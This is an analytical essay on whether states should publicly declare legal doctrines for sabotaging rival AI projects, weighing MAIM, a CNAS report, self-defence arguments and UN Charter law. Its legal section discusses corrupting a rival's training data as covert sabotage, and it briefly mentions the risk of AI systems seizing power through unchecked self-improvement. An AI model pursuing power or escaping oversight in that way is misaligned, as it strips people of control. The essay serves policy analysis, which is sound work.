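# Declared Legal Doctrines for Sabotaging AI Projects: Deterrence or Licence to Attack

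## What a declared sabotage doctrine is, and the two ways it could work

A declared sabotage doctrine is a state's public statement of the conditions under which it would disable a foreign AI project and its legal justification for doing so. The means could range from hacking and covert sabotage to bombing. The idea comes from strategists who liken the race for advanced AI to the nuclear arms race. Its best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a March 2025 proposal in which the threat of sabotage by rivals deters any state from seeking AI dominance. Announcing the conditions in advance might keep rivals away from dangerous projects and stop attackers from striking at will, but it might also give an attacker a ready-made excuse.

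### Why a state might want to stop a rival's project

Two fears drive proposals of this kind. One is that a rival will get so far ahead in AI that it can dictate to everyone else. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers a version of this in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, a hostile press account, Stokes wants Washington to prepare for China reaching AGI first. His options include sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, with missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous. TechRadar also takes him to think AGI is inevitable, but in the CNAS summary he declines to judge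 whether or when it will arrive. These options are one analyst's list, not American policy.

The other fear is that the rival will lose control of what it builds. In the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, calls the risk of AI systems seizing power exceptionally high. His remedies are transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and probably a slowdown, rather than sabotage. But a government that shared his estimate would have reason to worry about a laboratory on another continent.

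What a rival could do to avoid sabotage depends on what the threatening state fears. A state that fears an accident might relent if the rival showed good safeguards, but one that fears dominance has little reason to, because good safeguards make a leading project more useful to its owner.

Sabotage looks feasible because the most ambitious AI projects depend on very large data centres, which are hard to hide and harder to move. Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the "cloud" consists of buildings at fixed addresses within reach of a drone. On 1 March 2026 Iranian strikes knocked three Amazon sites offline. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes direct drone hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage from debris at a third in Bahrain. Amazon's statement,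 in The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, also describes two direct hits and one near miss, and the company confirmed disruption to roughly 60 services. The outages affected banks, payment systems and other ordinary customers. The strikes are good evidence that such buildings are exposed, but weak evidence on the other questions here. A data centre in the middle of the United States or China would be much harder to hit with a drone, though not obviously harder to hack.

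### A plan, a threat and a reason

A state can hold a secret plan to attack, make a public threat, or make a public threat and give a legal reason for it. A secret plan cannot warn a rival, because even a rival that suspects the plan exists doesn't know which action would trigger the attack. A public threat identifies that action, as in "train a system of this kind and we will disable it". Strategists call a state's public statements about when it would use force declaratory policy.

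A threat doesn't need a legal argument behind it, and an attack that follows a threat doesn't show what the threat was meant to do. At the start of April 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they would target US companies. Pattanaik (2026), in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, relays a report of damage to Amazon's Bahrain operation a day later. The report relies on one person who spoke to the *Financial Times*; Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. The dates are consistent with the announcement being either a warning that failed or a justification for a decision already made.

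With a bare threat, a state only tells its rival what will happen. If it adds a legal reason, it also commits itself to the claim that the attack would be lawful, which implies that any other state may do the same under the same conditions. The legal reason also reaches people the threat was not aimed at, such as allied governments deciding whether to join a protest, diplomats at the United Nations, and the state's own military lawyers. Evidence that threats deter does not by itself show that legal reasons do, so the relevant comparison is between a threat with a legal reason and the same threat without one.

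### The rules on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars members from "the threat or use of force" against other states. Because the ban covers threats, announcing a sabotage doctrine might be unlawful even before any attack. *The Right of States to Use Armed Force*, a law-review article, identifies only two express exceptions to this ban: self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and enforcement action that the Security Council authorises.

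A High-level Panel that reported to the United Nations in 2004 wrote that member states often violated the Charter's rules on the use of force in its first 44 years, and used military force hundreds of times. Where the law restrains a strong state, it probably does so by making a strike harder politically rather than militarily, through domestic opposition, lost allies, protest and sanctions.

In the case that strategists care about most, an attack on an American or Chinese AI project, the target country could veto authorisation by the Security Council. Article 42 lets the Council take military action to keep the peace, but under Article 27 such a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, including those of all five permanent members, two of which are the United States and China. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement.

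That leaves self-defence. Article 51, the last article of the United Nations' *Chapter VII*, preserves an "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". An armed attack is a grave use of force, so lesser hostile acts do not trigger the right. A state that invokes the article must immediately report its measures to the Security Council, as quoted in the legal commentary *Ch.VII Action with Respect to Threats to the Peace*. Some lawyers take "occurs" to mean that the attack must have begun, while others hold that "inherent" retains an older right in customary law to strike first against an imminent attack.

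The usual statement of the older right comes from a dispute over a steamboat. During a rebellion in Upper Canada in 1837, American sympathisers used the *Caroline* to supply rebels on an island in the Niagara River. On the night of 29 December, a force from the Canadian side crossed into the United States, drove off the crew, set the ship on fire and sent it over the falls. An American died. When Britain pleaded self-defence, Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, answered that it would have to show a necessity "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation", and that the force used was neither unreasonable nor excessive. Britain accepted the standard, and the Nuremberg Tribunal applied the same words to Germany's invasion of Norway and Denmark. Webster had good reason to make the test strict because he spoke for the state whose territory the raiders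 had entered, whereas the prospective attacker writes a declared sabotage doctrine.

Force that meets Webster's test is anticipatory self-defence: force against an attack that has not begun but is imminent. Many states accept it and others reject it. Preventive self-defence is force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and most states and lawyers regard it as unlawful. (Vocabulary varies. The United Nations panel calls the imminent case "pre-emptive" and uses "anticipatory" for both.)

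The panel's example of a threat that is claimed to be real but not imminent was a state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent. People who would permit force in such a case argue that some harms are too great to wait for, and that acting early may do less damage, for example by destroying a reactor before there can be fallout or a nuclear exchange. The panel replied that good arguments for preventive action should go to the Security Council, and that if the Council refused, there would by definition be time for persuasion, negotiation and deterrence. *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, is slightly more permissive. It argues that preventive war can be justified, but only within a rule-governed institution that protects vulnerable countries against unjustified intervention.

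Sabotaging an AI project seems to count as preventive. A rival that trains a powerful model has attacked nobody, and harm would follow only if the model worked and the rival then misused it or lost control of it. An advocate of sabotage can answer that the last chance to stop such a system may come well before harm is imminent. The same argument is made about nuclear weapons, but there is less agreement about what the danger from AI looks like. Neither reply to that argument fits AI well, because the main rivals can't use the Council against each other because of the veto, and a state that writes its own doctrine creates rules without an institution.

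### Restraint and licence

The restraining effect is any fall in attacks, or in the projects that provoke them, caused by announcing the doctrine. The licensing effect is any rise in attacks that happens because the announcement makes them easier to justify. Each effect could act on two parties, so there are four claims that evidence might support or weaken.

| Effect | Acts on | Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
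|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraining | The rival | The rival avoids the line | The rival halts or alters a project at the stated line, where a bare threat had not moved it | The rival crosses the line, or hides the project |
| Restraining | The announcing state | The state keeps to its own line | Officials drop an attack they wanted because the rival had not crossed the line | The state attacks anyway, or redraws the line first |
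| Licensing | The announcing state | An attack becomes easier to defend | Allies and voters object less than they did to a similar unannounced attack, and the state strikes where it once held back | Objections are as strong as before |
| Licensing | Other states | Others copy the claim | Governments cite the doctrine for attacks of their own | Governments reject the claim and continue to treat such attacks as unlawful |

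The claim that other states would copy the doctrine has the longest history. "Allowing one to so act is to allow all", the United Nations panel wrote of preventive force. *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* (2016) warns that without constraints on acting early, states will be tempted to forestall attacks that might never come, and more political conflicts will turn military. Its example is the competitive mobilisation before the First World War. In the AI case, the state most likely to copy the doctrine may not be the one it was aimed at. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of MAIM from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Russia could just as easily use a legal claim that the United States wrote with China in mind. TechRadar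 asks whether such a doctrine would also justify China in bombing American data centres.

All four claims could be true at once, so what matters is the balance, and a little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the chance that the rival crosses the line, *q* the chance of an attack if it does, *s* the chance of an attack if it does not, and *c* the expected number of attacks by states that copy the claim. Then

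expected attacks = *pq* + (1 − *p*)*s* + *c*.

Restraint lowers *p* and *s*, while licence raises *q* and *c*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that under a bare threat *p* is 0.6, *q* is 0.3, *s* is 0.1 and there is no copying. Expected attacks are then 0.22. Suppose that adding a legal reason cuts *p* to 0.4 and *s* to 0.05 but doubles *q* to 0.6. Expected attacks rise to 0.27, even though the rival is more cautious and the announcing state is less likely to attack a rival that complies. If *p* had fallen to 0.2, expected attacks would have dropped to 0.16. The break-even value of *p* is a little above 0.3, and any copying lowers it.

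The terms *p* and *q* also depend on each other. A rival stays back from the line partly because it believes an attack would follow, so a higher *q* may be what lowers *p*. On that view, a doctrine can't restrain rivals without giving some licence to attack. Someone who thinks the projects themselves could end in catastrophe might also count dangerous projects as well as attacks, and accept 0.27 attacks instead of 0.22 if it meant a third fewer such projects.

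IAPS separates two claims that readers of MAIM have tended to confuse. The first is that rivals already stand ready to sabotage one another, and the second is that they should make this arrangement more likely and more stable. If the first claim is true, *q* is high before anyone announces a doctrine, so a legal reason would license few additional attacks and would mainly serve to lower *s*. If it is false, an announcement could lead to attacks that nobody would otherwise have made.

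### The parts of a doctrine

A doctrine meant to restrain anyone has to settle five things: what triggers an attack, what standard of proof applies, which means are permitted, who decides, and what ends the attack. The United Nations panel set a precedent for writing such rules down. It listed five tests for the Security Council to apply before authorising force: a serious threat, a proper purpose, last resort, proportional means, and a reasonable chance of success without making things worse. It also wanted individual states to subscribe to these tests. The panel warned that the tests would not automatically produce agreement, and the same caution applies to a sabotage doctrine.

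The trigger is the condition that would justify an attack under the doctrine. MAIM's main example is intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. A trigger can restrain only if the rival can tell whether a project has met it.

The standard of proof is how sure the attacker must be that the rival has met the trigger. Without one, even a doctrine with a precise trigger leaves the attacker free to act on suspicion. The United Nations panel asked for credible evidence of both capability and specific intent. Intent is always hard to prove, and with AI so is capability, because the evidence is on a company's own computers. TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI.

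Permitted means are the kinds of attack the doctrine allows once its trigger is met. Breaking into a laboratory's network and bombing its power supply differ greatly in who gets hurt and in how the law treats them. Article 41 of the UN Charter lists interrupting communications among measures short of armed force, so a lawyer has some room to argue that a purely disruptive cyberattack also falls short of armed force, but not that a missile strike does. A state could also set a separate trigger for each means, so that early signs justified less severe attacks than later ones.

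The decision to sabotage a project might rest with a head of government alone, a cabinet, a legislature or a group of allies. Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state first judges for itself whether it may act in self-defence and reports to the Security Council afterwards. Requiring more people to agree in advance can bind the announcing state more closely to the doctrine's terms, but it also slows the state's response.

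The condition that ends the attack is the part of a doctrine easiest to leave out. Webster's test already implies a limit, since an act justified by necessity must stay within that necessity. For an AI project, the stopping point might be a halt to training or inspectors on site. It should follow from the attack's purpose. A state that attacks to prevent a loss of control can stop when the system is off, but one that attacks to keep its lead could always find a reason to go on. Without a stated end, a rival that had already been attacked once would gain nothing by complying.

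## What the proposals would have states announce

The proposals that come closest to a declared sabotage doctrine settle some of these five points and leave the others open. They also differ on whether an attacker needs a legal reason. The MAIM paper gave a strategic reason, and one of its authors later argued from self-defence. Stokes recommended that the American government first work out when it might want to intervene.

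### Sabotage as the default

MAIM is the work of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They predict that if one state rushes to build superintelligence, its rivals will try to stop it, because they will fear domination or an accident and because the project is fairly easy to damage. They conclude that the leading AI powers already live under a mutual threat of sabotage, whether or not any of them has announced it.

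The wording of the prediction varies. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a summary of the proposal, says states that want to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". Another version of the summary says they may threaten to sabotage destabilising projects as a deterrent. A government that copied the first wording into an official statement would be claiming a right to attack any competitor. One that copied the second would be claiming only a right to threaten, and only against destabilising projects. The word "preventively" is also legally awkward, because most states and lawyers regard preventive force as unlawful.

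In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) support the prediction by noting that spies and military hackers already watch rival technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. This is a good reason to think the American and Chinese governments have plans, or soon will, but a weaker reason to think either would use them. An agency can prepare an attack routinely, but a head of government who orders one against a nuclear-armed rival has to consider retaliation.

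Besides predicting MAIM, *Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to "clarify the escalation ladder", which runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to strikes on data centres. It also recommends making each state's readiness to attack common knowledge, meaning that each side is ready, knows the other is ready, and knows that the other knows. A rival whose servers failed could then take the failure for a limited warning rather than the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should tie sabotage to concrete national security interests, hold talks on where the red lines lie, and build transparency and verification. They also advise states not to protect their own projects so heavily that the protection looks like escalation.

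Another recommendation is to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary AI services. Threatening the systems behind a rival's everyday consumer applications would make a state's threat less believable and leave the rival with nothing to gain by holding back. The distinction is hard to apply to a data centre, because the same building may train a frontier model and run a bank's customer service. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf cut off banks and payment systems along with other services. Hackers might be able to disrupt one kind of computing and spare the other, which is not possible with a missile strike.

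MAIM's proponents say that they do not advocate attacks. This describes their prediction fairly but their advice less completely. They recommend a credible threat in the hope that no state will have to carry it out, but a threat is credible only if the state making it is prepared to do so.

The chapter on deterrence contains no legal argument. Its reason for sabotage is that states want to survive and will act accordingly, which explains why a state might attack but does not justify the attack. A government that adopted the chapter as it stands would have a declaratory policy, but no answer for allies and diplomats who asked what right it had to attack.

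### From a motive to a claim of self-defence

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre, came closer to a legal claim in September 2025. Their essay is a reply to critics in *AI Frontiers*, a publication that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds, so it is the case for the defence. Their argument has several steps:

1. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons so advanced that they undermined nuclear deterrence.
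2. Its rivals could not rely on its promises. Russia, for instance, would take no comfort from an American assurance that superintelligence was for peaceful purposes.
3. The rivals would therefore see the project as an imminent threat to their existence.
4. Pursuing total dominance in this way can be considered an act of war.
5. Threatening to sabotage the project is therefore self-defence, and can be a "proportionate and justifiable response".

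Much of this vocabulary comes from the law on the use of force, but the essay cites neither the UN Charter nor any case. The Charter's term, in Article 51, is "armed attack" rather than "act of war", and whether a research project could ever amount to an armed attack is a question for lawyers. The argument's weak point, on its own terms, is the move from the third step to the fourth. The third step is a prediction about how frightened governments will feel. Webster's test in the *Caroline* affair required Britain to show necessity, and a government's fear is at most evidence of necessity.

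The fifth step covers a threat, but the essay also defends attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI with no human involvement. Many readers will accept the threat more readily than the attack. The UN Charter bans both, so a state would need a legal defence as soon as it announced the doctrine.

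Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the bid for dominance instead, and that the threat only keeps a balance of power. But the bid and the threat can both be coercive, though one state's bid may make another's threat more excusable.

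How excusable an attack would be depends partly on whether superintelligence would bring dominance as directly as the first step assumes. In the summary of his CNAS report, Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically turn into geopolitical power, because a state would still need to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, which would sometimes prove unworkable. He is writing about human-level systems, and Hendrycks and Khoja about vastly superhuman ones, so the two positions don't strictly conflict. Still, if turning capability into power takes years, rivals have time to negotiate, protest or catch up, and an attack on the day the system is finished looks premature. If it takes weeks, as a sudden run of AI-led research might allow, the argument from survival is much stronger.

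Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to America's "preemption" of Iran's nuclear programme, and reserve "preventive war" for what a state with a weak AI sector, such as Russia, might resort to if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. But the United Nations panel's example of a threat that is not yet imminent was a state acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons. By that standard, an attack on an AI project that resembles Iran's programme is preventive too.

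They concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but they expect norms to adapt. They point out that mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power deters the other because neither could survive the exchange, would have sounded absurd in 1930. As security experts grasp what superintelligence would mean, opinion should become more accepting of disruption in the name of self-preservation. At that point, they write, "it will not be difficult for states to diplomatically and domestically justify" their actions.

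The nuclear example shows that strategic ideas can change a great deal within a generation, but not that they change toward permitting attacks. Mutual assured destruction made it normal to hold weapons in readiness, and it worked by making a first strike look suicidal. The norm that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would make a first strike acceptable.

Their sentence about justification is also the plainest statement in these texts of something like a licensing effect, and it comes from supporters of the idea. It does not quite describe a licensing effect, because they expect attacks to become easier to justify as fear of superintelligence spreads, whether or not states announce a doctrine. But they also want governments to formally tie sabotage to national security interests in advance, and a government that had done so would have its justification ready when opinion shifted.

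### An exercise instead of an announcement

The CNAS summary recommends that the American government run an exercise on when and how it might step in against a Chinese AGI project. Officials would play through a crisis and see what they wanted to do, when, and what went wrong. Stokes does not propose a public doctrine, and the exercise would be equally useful whether the government later wanted to declare a trigger or keep its plans secret.

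At an online event the week after the report came out, Stokes went further, saying that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. If the agencies settled in advance what counted as enough evidence, a president would find it harder to order an attack based on a rumour. But the agencies might also use the process to prepare a case for an attack and then wait for a chance to use it. Much would depend on whether they wrote down the standard before they saw the evidence, and on whether anyone outside the agencies could hold them to it.

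Stokes argues that stealing or reverse engineering China's technology is legally and morally justified because of China's own alleged theft of American intellectual property. This argument doesn't extend to sabotage, because a past theft might excuse copying a design but is a poor reason to destroy a data centre.

For cyberattacks he relies more on custom than on law. According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, he argues that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice short of war, whereas bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed. This makes it plausible that a cyberattack would provoke a smaller response than bombing would. But the cyberattacks that states tolerate are mostly thefts and intrusions, and a successful attack on the project a government considered its most important would test that tolerance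 much more severely.

Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes passages about a "laggard state" that might sabotage the systems of the "leading state". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the terms fit either country, and by most current accounts China is behind. An American strategist who makes the argument in these terms describes China's options as well as his own government's.

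### The parts side by side

Set against the five parts of a doctrine, with the legal reason added, the texts compare as follows.

| Part | MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja | CNAS summary and Stokes's remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reason | None; the reason is strategic | Self-defence against a bid for dominance, with no law cited | None for sabotage; China's past theft as grounds for stealing technology |
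| Trigger | Destabilising projects, chiefly intelligence recursion | Intelligence recursion, with other lines left vague at first and clarified in talks | China close to AGI, or already in possession of it |
| Standard of proof | None fixed | The rival's perception of an imminent threat | For American agencies to work out |
| Permitted means | A ladder from espionage to strikes on data centres | The same ladder, whether or not anyone can trace the attack | Infiltration and cyberattack, with bombing last |
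| Who decides | Each state for itself | Each state for itself, after talks if possible | The US government, informed by an exercise |
| What ends the attack | None fixed | None for a single attack; the whole arrangement should give way to verification after some years | None fixed |

The triggers are the most developed part of the proposals, and they are incompatible. Stokes's recommendation depends on AGI as a threshold, but Hendrycks and Khoja name "AGI" as an example of a vacuous threshold, one that could not shape a rival's expectations because nobody agrees on what it means. Stokes himself warns that the phases of the race (both states pursuing AGI, one on the cusp, one having it, and finally both having it) might blur together if AGI does not arrive at a definite and visible moment. He also wants the government to find a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key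 performance thresholds. A performance threshold would make a better trigger than AGI itself, provided that the rival knew what it was.

Intervening to stop China from *developing* AGI means attacking before the system exists, when the evidence is poorest. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, objects that such strikes would rest on how the data centres might be used in the future. Waiting until the system exists would provide better evidence, but an attack might then come too late to achieve much, since copies of the software could be elsewhere.

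Intelligence recursion is more specific than AGI, since Hendrycks and Khoja exclude today's AI-assisted research from it, and it combines both fears behind MAIM. A company that let AI systems design their successors at machine speed might pull far ahead, and with so little human oversight, it might also lose control. Loss of control would worry the allies of the company's home country too, so more governments could agree on recursion as a trigger than on a simple lead in AI, though critics doubt that anyone could detect it in time.

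The essay also contains what amounts to a second trigger. If a rival hardened its projects against attack and refused transparency and negotiation despite earlier, milder sabotage, the essay argues, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". But a company might harden its data centres to protect them from criminals or a third country, or because it had just been sabotaged, in which case the defences put up in response to one attack would help justify another.

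Hendrycks and Khoja don't think that every line needs to be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and nobody has yet brought down the American power grid. They add that law relies on deliberately loose words such as "reasonable" and still constrains people. The grid example is weaker than it looks, because a state knows when it has blacked out a country, while a laboratory might honestly believe that its research was still AI-assisted when a rival judged it autonomous. The legal comparison overlooks the role of courts. "Reasonable" constrains a driver or an employer because a court will eventually decide what it meant, and no court could impose a meaning on the United States and China.

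In the essay, the attacker makes that decision. Projects are "disrupted whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", so an honest but badly informed government could attack by mistake. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence could cause premature attacks, but attribute this danger to the race to superintelligence rather than to MAIM. They are right that the danger would exist without MAIM, but it is more useful to ask whether an announcement makes mistakes less common. Of the proposals, transparency and verification might do so, but both depend on the rival's cooperation.

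For the worst case, in which talks have failed to produce a shared understanding, they suggest that "early escalations themselves act as a message" that a line has been crossed. A declared doctrine is attractive because it tells rivals where the line is before they cross it. Here, a rival would find out only by being attacked, without fair warning. If the attack was mild, the rival may still learn in time to avoid a worse one, so the idea could limit escalation.

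Another difficulty is that the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are secret. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on the victim identifying the attacker, since a laboratory that expects mysterious failures has a reason to hesitate whoever causes them. This may be true of deterrence, but secrecy is hard to reconcile with a legal justification. A state that invokes self-defence under Article 51 must report its actions to the Security Council, which a covert saboteur will not do. In practice, the state would legally justify only the open attacks at the top of the ladder and deny the rest, so the public could judge only the most violent part of the policy.

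Unattributed sabotage also weakens the announcing state's promise of restraint. If a Chinese project that had stayed well within the declared limits suffered an unexplained failure, China could not tell whether the United States had broken its promise, Russia had sabotaged it, or a cooling pump had worn out.

The least developed part of these proposals is what a rival gains by staying within the declared limits. Rehman and colleagues object that a state that halts its own project loses much the same as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats tied to especially risky methods would steer a rival towards safer ones, and that the rival would spend money and time preparing for sabotage even if no attack came. The first answer is more promising, but it works only if the safer methods really are exempt from sabotage. A state that used them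 successfully might still end up with superintelligence, and on Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning it would then threaten its rivals' survival just as much. They also insist that states cannot trust one another's assurances about superintelligence, so it is hard to see why states would trust an assurance about sabotage without some form of inspection to back it.

### Limits that both sides sign

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk, have drafted a treaty under which the parties would agree on thresholds for the amount of computing used to train AI systems, track the specialised chips needed to exceed them, and specify what members may do to a violator. Both sides can measure computing in the same units, which is not true of autonomy or general intelligence. A government accused of breaking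 the limit would also have agreed to it, whereas a doctrine announced by Washington would hold China to a limit set by the United States.

The obvious difficulty with a treaty is getting states to sign it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states will be slow to accept verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. They describe minimal forms of MAIM that need no new treaty, and more stable forms that include verification and enforcement. Their best case is therefore fairly close to MIRI's, though they and MIRI disagree about what should come first. MAIM could lead to a treaty if the threats frightened governments into negotiating, but it would make verification harder if governments responded by hiding their projects and burying their data centres. In October 2026 the legal scholar Peter Salib proposed a milder form of pressure, the threat of trade measures.

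### Analysts' proposals and governments' positions

Hendrycks, Khoja, Stokes and the MIRI researchers are private citizens, and their proposals don't commit any government. A rival may not separate private proposals from government policy so clearly. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, treats the CNAS report as a sign of where American policy may be heading. It notes that Kurt Campbell, later the White House coordinator for the Indo-Pacific, helped found the think tank, and that such ideas could pass through the "revolving door" into official policy.

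The editorial is hostile and in places unfair. It quotes Stokes's remark that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications" as an admission that he wanted policy impact from the start. In the full remark, he compared AI with nuclear weapons and recommended that officials understand the technology before deciding what to do about it. But the editorial also makes an argument that a less partisan critic could share. It warns that the global digital order will collapse if any country may label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. It also tells Washington that "China will not let this fantasy succeed," without saying how.

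A think-tank report discussing such strikes was enough to prompt an editorial in one state newspaper about minds "warped by Cold War fantasy". Neither the report nor the editorial is official doctrine. The editorial is also a poor guide to how Beijing would react to a formal American announcement, which would have the president's backing and include a legal justification that Beijing could contest.

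The American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to the introduction to the CNAS report. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use such talks to clarify their red lines, and Stokes wants AGI on the agenda.

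## Whether the law would support the announced claim

Hendrycks and Khoja argue from self-defence without citing any law, so a government that adopted their argument would have to find the law itself. Its lawyers would first ask whether a planned act of sabotage breaks any rule. Only if it does would they need a justification. Four rules matter, in rough order of gravity:

- An armed attack opens the right of self-defence. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, reserved the term for the gravest uses of force.
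- A use of force breaches Article 2(4) of the UN Charter even when it is not grave enough to be an armed attack.
- A prohibited intervention is coercion of another state over something it may decide for itself, such as its economic or political system. Lawyers call these matters its *domaine réservé*.
- A breach of sovereignty is interference on another state's territory without its consent, whether or not it coerces anybody. States disagree about whether this is a rule in its own right.

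The sections below apply these rules to the ladder that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose, starting with its mildest rung.

### Espionage

Governments spy without giving a legal justification, and no general treaty forbids peacetime espionage. Lawyers who consider it unlawful mostly argue that it violates sovereignty. Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, surveys the dispute in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (2025). Some of the scholars he cites conclude that most peacetime espionage is prohibited, while a minority deny that sovereignty prohibits espionage as such.

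Governments are similarly divided over hacking. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, lists Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, France, Germany, Iran and the Netherlands among the states that treat sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break even if it breaks no other. Canada took the same view in 2022. The UK government accepts sovereignty as a general principle, but holds that any ban on cyber conduct beyond the ban on intervention needs a clear basis in custom or treaty. In 2020 the US Defense Department's top lawyer came close to the British position, saying there did not appear to be a rule that every infringement of sovereignty in cyberspace is unlawful.

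So an American or British doctrine could include spying on AI laboratories with little legal difficulty, at least as those governments interpret the law. But spying and sabotage start with the same kind of break-in. The Pentagon's policy of "defend forward", as Lubin describes it, includes placing malware on an adversary's networks in peacetime, ready for use. A laboratory that found such code could not easily tell whether the intruder meant to read its files or wreck them.

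### Covert sabotage of a training run

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, have written about sabotaging a rival's AI more directly than anyone else. Their article appears in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point. It concerns data poisoning, which means corrupting the examples an AI system learns from so that it learns the wrong things. The target they consider is China, whose mass collection of data they regard as an advantage in the AI race.

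They add a third exception, the consent of the state concerned, to the two in the Charter's ban on the use of force, and they read self-defence as covering imminent armed attacks. But they argue that poisoning data would probably not be a use of force. If so, the saboteur needs no exception to the ban, and the long debate over how imminent an attack must be is irrelevant.

The next question is whether the operation would violate the rule against intervention, which depends more on the saboteur's intended outcome than on the corruption of the data. If the United States meant to dictate China's choices, or to deprive it of a protected prerogative, the operation might be coercive. Corn and Jensen would judge this case by case, and they admit that there is little state practice to go on. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, just as they find none for espionage. They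 conclude that a carefully designed operation might break no rule, but add that they do not advocate such an operation.

On this argument, a state that sabotages a training run does not need to claim self-defence. It can say that nothing forbids what it did. But if poisoning a rival's data is lawful anyway, it is about as lawful against a modest project as against one that has crossed a declared doctrine's red line. Crossing the line then makes no legal difference, and a rival that respects it gains no legal protection.

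Sabotage on this rung is also more likely to be a prohibited intervention if it is announced. Coercion depends on what the saboteur wants, which is open to argument when the operation is secret. A public warning that a project will fail unless the government changes course removes that doubt, because its stated purpose is to dictate a choice, and whether to develop AI is surely a choice a state may ordinarily make for itself.

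The argument is also easiest to make for a government that shares the British view of sovereignty. Corn and Jensen discuss sovereignty in *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023), the longer chapter behind the article, and its abstract still concludes that "carefully crafted precision tools" might cross no legal threshold. But in Germany's or France's view, a remote operation that damaged a laboratory's systems could be unlawful even without coercion.

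Precise sabotage of an AI project is hard to achieve. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a November 2025 workshop where lawyers and military specialists discussed how a poisoned model could pass its faults to other systems that depend on it, for example by writing their code. They agreed that the effects of such sabotage would be hard to foresee. A state that wanted to prevent a rival from losing control of its AI would have a particular reason for caution, since corrupted training might leave the rival with a less predictable system rather than no system.

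Finally, Corn and Jensen wrote about data, whereas MAIM involves stopping a very large project. Sabotage that erased months of work on thousands of chips might cause no physical damage and still cost billions. France said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating a cyber operation without physical effects as a use of force. If other governments classed the sabotage of a training run as a use of force, the saboteur would need one of the three exceptions.

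### Open attacks and physical damage

The best-known precedent for breaking machinery with code is Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges and that the United States and Israel reportedly built together. Corn and Jensen note that many people call it a use of force, though no state has formally said so. The closest equivalent for an AI project would be an attack on a data centre's cooling or power controls that burned out its chips. This would probably be a use of force, since it would be odd to call it force if the attacker used explosives but not if the attacker used software.

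For most lawyers, whether a use of force is also an armed attack depends on its scale and effects. The United States has taken a broader view. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. By that standard, an American cyberattack that unlawfully destroyed Chinese hardware would entitle China to respond with force, even if the damage was modest.

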